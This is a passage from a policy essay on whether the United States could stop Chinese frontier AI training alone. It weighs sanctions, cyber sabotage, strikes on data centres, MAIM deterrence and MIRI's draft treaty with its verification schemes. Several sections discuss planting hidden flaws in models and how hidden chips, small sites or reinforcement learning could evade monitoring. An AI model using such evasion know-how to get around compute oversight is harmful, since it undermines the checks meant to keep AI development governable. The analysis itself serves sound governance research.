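The US government could also freeze the developer's dollar accounts and punish foreign banks that deal with it. Such sanctions can do a lot of damage, but they work slowly. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in 2015, three years after the United States and Europe sharply tightened sanctions on its oil and banks. North Korea has tested five more nuclear bombs since the United Nations first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in 2006. A 100-day training run would be over long before such sanctions had much effect.

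China could also retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China raised its own to 125% and restricted exports of rare earths, and about a month later both governments agreed to cut the tariffs. That dispute was about trade, but it suggests that Washington would struggle to sustain a complete economic break with China for as long as a halt required.

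Sanctions would probably work better as a warning. If the US government announced in advance that any company training above the threshold would lose access to American banks and customers, a firm like ByteDance, which earns a lot abroad, might decide that a bigger model was not worth it. A state laboratory with no foreign business would have much less to lose.

### Covert disruption

Covert disruption includes hacking the developer's computers, sabotage by people at the site and tampering with equipment before it arrives. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's analysis for IAPS, ranks cyberattacks as the least severe kind of attack, well below missile strikes. States already hack each other routinely, so a cyberattack is less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

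A cyberattack is also less likely to stop a training run for long. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. A training run can recover much faster than a centrifuge plant if the hardware survives. Meta's Llama 3 run was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours and still finished, so hackers who only crashed a run might delay it by just a few hours.

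To cause a longer delay, the attackers would have to damage equipment or make the developer distrust the model. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or just claim to have done so, which might make its owner afraid to use it for military purposes. This could help a government that fears a Chinese military advantage, but it is a strange method for anyone who fears losing control of AI, because it would either make a dangerous model less reliable or let training continue while the developer searched for a flaw.

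China would probably respond in kind. The United States has more to lose from such an exchange because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and would still be using it to serve customers during a halt on training. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax".

Covert methods may also become less effective. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think better AI-driven surveillance could make sabotage increasingly difficult. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, governments could threaten them only with military strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

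### Military strikes

Yudkowsky brought the idea of bombing data centres to a wide audience in a 2023 article for *Time*. He wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). He was describing how members of an international agreement should enforce it, not proposing that the United States act alone.

Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, comes closer to a unilateral policy in the CNAS report, published on 27 August 2026. He considers how the United States might respond if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and strikes on Chinese data centres, including preventive strikes before China had AGI. At an online event on 3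 September, he said agencies including the Defense Department and the NSA should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

Stokes asked the government to prepare for a decision, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to a general war. He formally recommended a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described this as a call to begin preparing drills. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, said that attacking data centres because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness". *“Extremely reckless”* (2026, in Chinese), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, accused Stokes of citing a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure.

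An assessment of the necessary intelligence seems sensible even for someone who opposes strikes, because it might show that the agencies could never get that intelligence. But Stokes wants to keep China from getting an advantage, which differs from the aim of a halt. He recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, but a government that considered the technology too dangerous to build would have no use for a stolen copy. He also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for risking a war over it.

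### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

Until 2026 nobody had good evidence of what happens when an army attacks a modern data centre. In the first days of March, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. The two sides attacked several more in the following weeks:

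| Date | Attack or threat |
|---|---|
| 5 March | US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran |
| 11 March | A missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah |
| 31 March | Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia |
| 1 April | An Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain |
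| 2 April | Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai |

*AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) describes the 5 March bombing, and a Georgia Tech analysis describes the later events. Some of the claims may be exaggerated. The Arab Gulf States Institute reports only limited shrapnel damage to an Oracle building in Dubai, after air defences intercepted something overhead.

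The attacks show that cheap weapons can disable a data centre without destroying it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems at the Amazon sites. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a source who contrasted a $5,000 drone with the $20 billion facility it could disable. AGSI reports a prolonged recovery in Bahrain, where the April attack then caused the second disruption in a month.

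Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could recover before the buildings were repaired. Amazon and other cloud companies advised clients to move their work to other regions. Responsible Statecraft explains that Gulf governments often could not, because their own laws required them to keep sensitive data inside the country. A developer in a large country would not have this problem, because it could move to another site in the same country. The attacks did not end the Gulf's plans to build AI data centres. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about those plans.

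These were cloud data centres, and nobody has reported that any of them was training a frontier model, so the evidence on how long a strike would delay training is indirect. Striking China would also be much harder than sending drones across the Gulf. Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, notes that most American and Chinese data centres are on home soil, which gives them some protection.

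### Why a stopped run could resume

Developers regularly save a copy of the model and everything else they need to resume training. For a model with a trillion weights, the saved files might take up 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A missile that destroyed the data centre would destroy the model only if the developer had kept every copy there.

The delay then depends mainly on how many other chips the developer can get:

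D = L + R + (T − t) × (N / N′ − 1).

Here D is the delay, L is the work lost since the last saved copy, and R is the time needed to restart elsewhere. T is the planned length of the run, t is the time already completed, N is the original number of chips, and N′ is the number of replacements. Suppose a strike destroys a site with 100,000 chips on day 60 of a 100-day run. The last saved copy is a few hours old, so L is close to zero, and the developer needs 30 days to restart.

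| Replacement chips | Delay |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 days |
| 50,000 | 70 days |
| 25,000 | 150 days |
| 10,000 | 390 days |

A private company might be unable to find 100,000 replacement chips. The Chinese government would have to take them from other users, but they would be less than 6% of the H100-equivalents in the country. Even if it needed longer than 30 days to make them work together, one strike would probably delay the training run by months rather than years. China could also make replacements. At Huawei's expected 2026 rate, it could produce the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in about six weeks, although that rate depends on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory.

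To stop runs for years, the United States would have to attack China's whole stock of chips. A run the size of the largest in 2025 would take only 2% to 3% of the chips in China, so preventing one would mean destroying about 97% or 98% of them, many at sites too small for satellites to find. Preventing a run of 10^28 FLOP would mean destroying at least 56%, or about a million chips. That is equivalent to 12 data centres the size of Horinger, but most sites are smaller, so the United States would have to hit more than 12 targets, and an attack on that scale would clearly be a war.

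Strikes would work better against a project that depended on one irreplaceable site. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Brookings adds that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated drone attacks or protect the power supply. Both points suggest that the biggest sites will remain vulnerable, but a developer who can continue on spare chips doesn't need to protect every site.

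### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival's AI project by force relies mainly on deterrence. In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and keeping strikes on data centres as a last resort. They argued that if every state expected this, none would make the attempt. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

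Hendrycks and his coauthors argued that MAIM already describes how AI powers would behave and that governments should try to make it more stable. Delaney tests the prediction about behavior by dividing it into three claims. He assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. A unilateral US halt would reverse those roles, as in the last column.

| Delaney's claim | His credence | The same claim for a US attempt to stop China |
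|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | The US expects this if China alone develops it |
| China then attacks US AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% | The US does this to Chinese projects |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | China backs down |

Each credence assumes that the claims above it are true, so the chance of all three is

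0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

These are one researcher's judgements, and Delaney gives none for the reversed case. In some respects, that case looks worse for Washington. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), concludes that preventive war over AGI is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. A United States that had stopped before reaching AGI would have no monopoly to protect.

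The third claim seems more favorable to Washington. Delaney thinks a state that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself would probably provoke escalation, whereas offering to slow down too would make a settlement easier. A country that had already halted could make that offer credibly, as long as its rival believed it had stopped.

Even if all three claims hold, the predicted minimum delay is only six months. A longer halt might require the United States to repeat the threat, and perhaps the attack, whenever China resumed training.

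#### Would rivals see the run and act in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, whose article for AI Frontiers raised the problem of observing a rival's progress, also worries that a sudden advance could catch a government off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spy agencies already have strong reasons to watch foreign AI projects, and that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but it does not help a unilateral halt, because they would improve visibility by having states inspect data centres and verify where chips are, and both measures would need China's help.

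They suggest that states should treat "intelligence recursion", AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, as a reason to intervene. In MIRI's article, David Abecassis objects that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs. But even months might not be enough, since the quickest of the well-known discoveries of hidden weapons programmes took up to 18 months. An agency looking only for large training runs might also miss recursion completely, because automated researchers mostly do inference.

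Another difficulty is that AI projects grow gradually. Delaney points out that a developer could add a few thousand chips at a time and never give its rivals an obvious moment to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how bad the attack would have to be. But most governments have little reason to take down the American power grid, while AI companies train larger models as part of their normal business. A compute threshold would at least show those companies where the limit was, although a rival could not easily confirm from outside that they had stayed within it.

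#### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make what may be the most damaging criticism of MAIM. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and so does a state that ignores the threat and suffers the attack. It may therefore decide to take the chance. If sabotage costs the state only its project, the project remains worthwhile as long as

(1 − p) × V > c,

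where p is the chance that sabotage succeeds, V is the value of finishing and c is the cost. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $6 billion. Even if sabotage succeeded 90% of the time, a government would still come out ahead if it valued success at more than $60 billion, and one that expected to dominate the world would value it far more.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would know that it was determined, and they could justify stronger action. These effects might make a race slower or safer, but a halt requires the rival to stop training.

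#### Could the sides avoid escalation?

Rehman and colleagues also fear that a state might attack too early because it had overestimated its rival's progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, another RAND analyst, doubts that intelligence would ever be reliable enough to justify a war, and sees no obvious threshold at which one should begin. Earlier calculations support the doubt about intelligence, since even with good tests, most of the sites flagged would be innocent unless the agencies had independent evidence to confirm the results.

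Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other whatever name anyone gave the situation. They argue that agreed steps of escalation would be safer than improvising, because each side could see the other's resolve and stop before a war. Their argument seems right if the alternative is an uncontrolled race between two frightened governments. It is less convincing if China sees its AI programme as ordinary economic development, because an American attack would then create the crisis that MAIM is supposed to manage.

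In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point to weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state can be fairly sure that it could retaliate and would know whom to hit, but a saboteur may fail or stay anonymous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by disabling a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who was responsible. But anonymity does weaken the threat as a way to enforce a halt, because a developer that thinks its cluster failed by accident will repair it and carry on.

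### Would threats drive training into hiding?

A government that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide its work. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then began a much larger secret weapons programme, which grew from a few hundred scientists to about 7,000 by 1991. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it produced a bomb. Historians still argue about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer, but it clearly made the programme harder to detect.

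Delaney's advice to supporters of MAIM shows how much the scheme depends on rivals choosing to leave their data centres vulnerable. He suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and giving them less than the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and hack them. A state that wanted to race would instead reinforce its sites and invest in distributed training. The United States could follow the advice at home, but it can't decide whether China does.

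Hendrycks and Khoja expect the time and money needed to defend a project against every kind of sabotage to discourage this, because the developer would fall behind its competitors. During an American halt, however, a Chinese developer would have fewer competitors to worry about. China could also hide a run on the scale of those in 2025 fairly cheaply by dividing it among small sites. Threats are more likely to deter a run of 10^28 FLOP, which is too big to hide this way.

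Some RAND analysts would rather remove the reasons for attacking. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the US AI ecosystem resilient enough that the country need not fear a rival's temporary lead, without slowing American progress. If the main danger is that China will use AI against the United States, resilience may be a better choice than sabotage. But it would offer little protection if a superintelligence escaped the control of whoever built it.

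### China and weaker states

The United States has faced a similar decision about China before. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear weapons programme before it could test a bomb. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. China had no nuclear weapons then, but it now has at least 600 warheads, and some of its missiles can reach American cities.

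Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They allow that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. That would also be a terrible time to intervene, because very little time would be left and the rival would have the most reason to resist. They add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces so many of the world's advanced chips.

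Whether such a risk could ever be worth taking depends on several quantities that people estimate very differently. A strike reduces the total expected harm only if

a × q × s > w × k,

where a is the chance that the site really holds a forbidden run, q is the chance that the run would lead to an AI catastrophe, s is the share of that danger the strike removes, w is the chance that it causes a nuclear war, and k is the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of an AI catastrophe.

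Suppose a is 90%, q is 10%, s is 20%, w is 5% and k is one half. The left side is then 1.8% and the right side 2.5%, so the strike does more harm than good. Someone who puts q at 50% gets 9% on the left and would favour the strike. Much of the disagreement between people like Yudkowsky, who consider superintelligence almost certain to be fatal, and their critics is about the value of q. But if China could resume within months and the strike removed only 2% of the danger, the left side would stay below 2% even if q was 100%. The likelihood of recovery therefore weakens the case for a strike even for people who are very worried about AI.

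A country without nuclear weapons could not threaten the United States in the same way. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a major war, while nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites since it first tested a nuclear weapon. A weaker state could still retaliate against data centres if attacked, as Iran did in the Gulf. Axios reports that US national security agencies have little spare computing capacity to replace wartime losses.

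At present, though, Washington would not need force in most of the countries where using it would be least dangerous. Much of the AI computing power outside the United States and China is in countries, such as the Gulf states, that depend on Nvidia and want good relations with Washington. A threat to stop supplying chips should be enough there. That could change as algorithms improve. If a dangerous run needed only a few thousand chips, heavily sanctioned governments could afford one, and another export ban would do little to deter them.

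## What would an agreement with China add?

An agreement could let American inspectors enter Chinese data centres and leave measuring equipment there. This would show what the chips at a known site are doing, which is the biggest gap in what the United States can learn by itself. The agreement would also let China check that American companies had stopped training. It would help much less with finding chips that China had hidden.

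Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by whose cooperation they need. A country can use five on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. In China, though, energy monitoring and whistleblowers would be much less useful without the state's cooperation. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the other country's permission. Location tracking and automatic reports of forbidden use need rules about how manufacturers build chips.

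*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between checking the work a country declares and ruling out work it doesn't declare. It proposes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail. Three use equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get around the equipment until researchers improve it, so an agreement signed now would depend heavily on inspectors and interviews.

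| Question | What the United States can learn alone | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips does China have? | Rough estimates from sales, customs and smuggling | A register of chips that inspectors can check |
| Where are they? | The largest sites, and a few smaller ones | Declared addresses and inspections at short notice |
| What are they doing? | Only what insiders or stolen logs reveal | Inspectors and monitoring devices on site |
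| Is China hiding any? | Very uncertain | Still uncertain, but with fewer unexplained chips |
| Has American training stopped? | Washington can find out, but Beijing cannot rely on its word | Evidence that Chinese inspectors collect themselves |

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must show inspectors its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

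The ban would limit training runs to about 1/350 of the computation used in the largest runs of 2025, and a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit. People could continue to use those models, but developers could train them only slightly further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, because such algorithms would make any fixed limit obsolete.

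Each government would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a declared facility. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but might have to move small clusters into larger buildings. Separate rules would require new chips to be tracked from the factory onward.

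An appendix gives a more gradual schedule, in which authorities register the biggest clusters first. Each cluster's deadline roughly matches the time it would need to complete a forbidden run.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10^24 FLOP | Time allowed for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 100 days |
| 16 | 2 years | Until year 2 |

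This schedule works less well for the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, because a cluster of 100 chips could reach that limit in 12 days, long before the cluster had to be registered.

A registered cluster of 100,000 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so occasional visits would not be enough. The treaty calls for continuous monitoring through methods such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power sensors and reruns of declared work. The IAEA already monitors nuclear facilities on this scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

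If monitoring still cannot rule out forbidden training, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. It would be expensive, because the chips could no longer serve customers, but it would work even if nobody could tell training from inference. The United States has no comparable option when it acts alone.

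States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, but they could rent monitored chips in member countries. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The treaty would still rely on force, but the United States and China would be on the same side against a third country.

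A register would also make American intelligence more useful. In the earlier example, a test with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate flagged 52 of 1,000 sites, of which only two were real. Suppose instead that monitors had cleared 950 of the innocent sites and that both forbidden runs were at undeclared ones. The same test would flag

2 × 0.95 + 48 × 0.05 = 4.3 sites,

and the chance that a flagged site was real would rise from 3.7% to 44%. Inspectors could visit all of them. If they found an undeclared cluster, they would have found a violation, whatever its chips were doing.

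### How would China know that American training had stopped?

China would have the same problem verifying an American halt. It has satellites and spies, and it can read American building permits and newspapers, but none of these would show whether a data centre in Texas was training a model or serving customers. If American companies stopped releasing new models, Chinese officials might suspect that they were keeping the new ones for internal or military use.

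China's task would be harder in one respect, because there is far more American computing power to account for. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, going by Epoch AI's estimates. If China lost track of 1% of them, those chips could perform

140,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP

in 100 days, more than the largest runs of 2025. If the United States lost track of 1% of the 1.8 million in China, the missing chips could perform only about 6 × 10^25.

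American inspectors could help the US government enforce a halt at home, but China would have little reason to believe their reports. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could undermine an agreement. The treaty they propose would let both countries run their own verification programmes and give both all the information that its technical staff collect.

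The two sides would also have to trust the equipment. China would not rely on a report from an Nvidia chip that the US might have altered, and the US would have the same doubt about Huawei chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a cluster's traffic without a processor that both sides must trust. This method covers only known clusters, so the two sides would need other methods for hidden ones.

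Verification by both countries matters even to people who want the United States to stop first and hope that China will follow. Chinese leaders would take a large risk if they followed a halt they could not confirm. Washington could invite Chinese inspectors into some American data centres before any treaty existed. This would expose some secrets, but would probably be more persuasive than an announcement.

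### Could chips keep serving users but not train?

Limiting the connections between groups of chips is one way to simplify monitoring. During training, the groups constantly exchange gradients, but groups that serve users can work separately and mostly send and receive text.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a group of chips sends one and receives one every 10 seconds, it needs

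2 × 1.34 × 10^12 / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second.

A group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, needs only

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second,

which is nearly 200,000 times less.

They then tested the idea, under MIRI's supervision, on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. The servers sent each other 2 to 3 gigabytes a second during training, but only about 10 kilobytes a second while generating text. Of the three kinds of inference they tried, generating images was the most demanding, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second would have allowed all three. They also tried DiLoCo, the method that lets sites train separately for long periods. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of at least 150 megabytes a second, which their monitor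 easily detected.

At 1 megabyte a second, sending a single gradient for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than two weeks. But compression like that used for Covenant-72B could cut this to about five hours, so the limit's safety margin is smaller than the factor of 200,000.

The test was also far from realistic. It used four chips and small models, and the software ran on machines the owner controlled, so a dishonest owner could easily have faked the readings. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so operators would need an exception for that.

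Link limits also do not prevent training inside a single group, so they suit a ban on frontier runs much better than a ban on all training above MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips has about the computing power of 180 H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it could complete 10^24 FLOP in about five months without any outside connection. A run the size of the largest in 2025 would take the same rack more than 150 years.

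Reinforcement learning is a more serious weakness, because most of the work can be inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. The online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that link limits alone might barely slow reinforcement learning, and recommends adding a stronger check, such as proof that the declared work accounts for more than 95% of a cluster's computation.

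Installation could be quick if nobody was trying to cheat. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could set up the software in a couple of person-weeks. Secure versions would take longer, as the essay's estimates show:

| Measure | Could governments install it securely with a year to prepare? |
|---|---|
| Removing fast cables between racks | Yes |
| Devices that limit each rack to about 100 kilobytes a second | Yes |
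| Rerunning a sample of the declared work | Probably |
| Proving that declared work uses nearly all the computation or memory | Probably, but nobody has demonstrated a robust version |
| Regularly wiping the chips' memory | Perhaps not |

Controls built into the chips would take longer still. Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development before such controls could withstand a capable state, and then more time to make new chips or modify old ones. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site to make sure nobody plugged the fast cables back in.

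### Would an agreement come too late?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for nine years, on and off, before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States halted training at the start of negotiations with China, the halt could therefore lose its effect long before the negotiations ended.

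None of the agreements that the US and China have made so far limits AI training. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments also expected to compare ways of testing models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should control major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how this would work.

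Governments can move faster after a scare. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were hard to detect from abroad. An equally quick deal on AI might cap the size of new data centres, which satellites can measure, and leave limits on their use for later. Existing sites could continue training, so this would not be a halt, but it would slow the problem's growth.

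Scher and colleagues also propose that the two countries build up to limits in stages, first making joint declarations, then sharing confidential lists of data centres and announcing large training runs in advance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could test methods for a later agreement. It rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and location checks based on signal delays as new but not invasive.

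The objection about speed is a good reason to start preparing now. But it is a weak argument for relying on a unilateral halt, because even with unlimited time, American agencies might never learn what was running inside every large Chinese data centre.

### Would inspections expose secrets?

American and Chinese companies would each have to let the other country's officials near their most valuable models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that careless verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

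Inspectors would not always need to see the models. A device can measure the amount of traffic even if the operator encrypts all of it. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain factories, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. MIRI's treaty would be more intrusive for medium-sized runs, because inspectors would review the code and data, though they could not take any away.

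Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to verify. MIRI's proposed treaty would use more automated checks there and allow less physical access. That may be the only arrangement either government would accept, but it would weaken inspection where a state could most easily hide a forbidden run.

### What if a country cheats or leaves?

MIRI's treaty would let a country request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. The operator could erase its logs in that time, but could not easily remove thousands of chips, since officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

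The main weakness is that the treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection unanimously. China could therefore block inspections of its own sites. The United States could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, but it would not learn what the site contained. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes such inspections harder to block, because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against them. Even so, no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

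Each country would also face at most 20 of these inspections a year. That should be enough to follow up good intelligence, but not to find hidden sites by searching at random. If a country had as many possible hiding places as Parshall counted in the United States, 20 random visits would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of 131 hidden sites.

A country could also leave the agreement. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a bomb, even though doing so brought sanctions. MIRI's proposed treaty requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country disable the other's chips, or moving important data centres to third countries.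 Both would be very hard to negotiate.

But even an agreement that China broke would give better warning than satellites can. If China expelled the inspectors and began a 100-day training run, Washington would know on the first day that something was wrong. If it relied only on its own intelligence, it might not confirm the run until 50 days were left.

### What would American agencies still have to find?

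Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Suppose China declared 95% of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside its borders. The other 90,000 could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, almost as much as the largest training runs of 2025 used, and could pass MIRI's limit in about eight hours. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

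American agencies would therefore need a good estimate of China's chips before the treaty began, to judge whether its declaration was plausible. MIRI's treaty would help by banning deliberate concealment from satellites and other national technical means, as several nuclear treaties did. If the treaty also kept new chips out of hidden sites, the undeclared stock would gradually wear out instead of growing.

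The agencies would also have to watch countries outside the treaty, where inspectors would have no right to go. To get a suspicious site in China inspected, the United States would have to present its evidence to a council that includes China, which could expose US sources.
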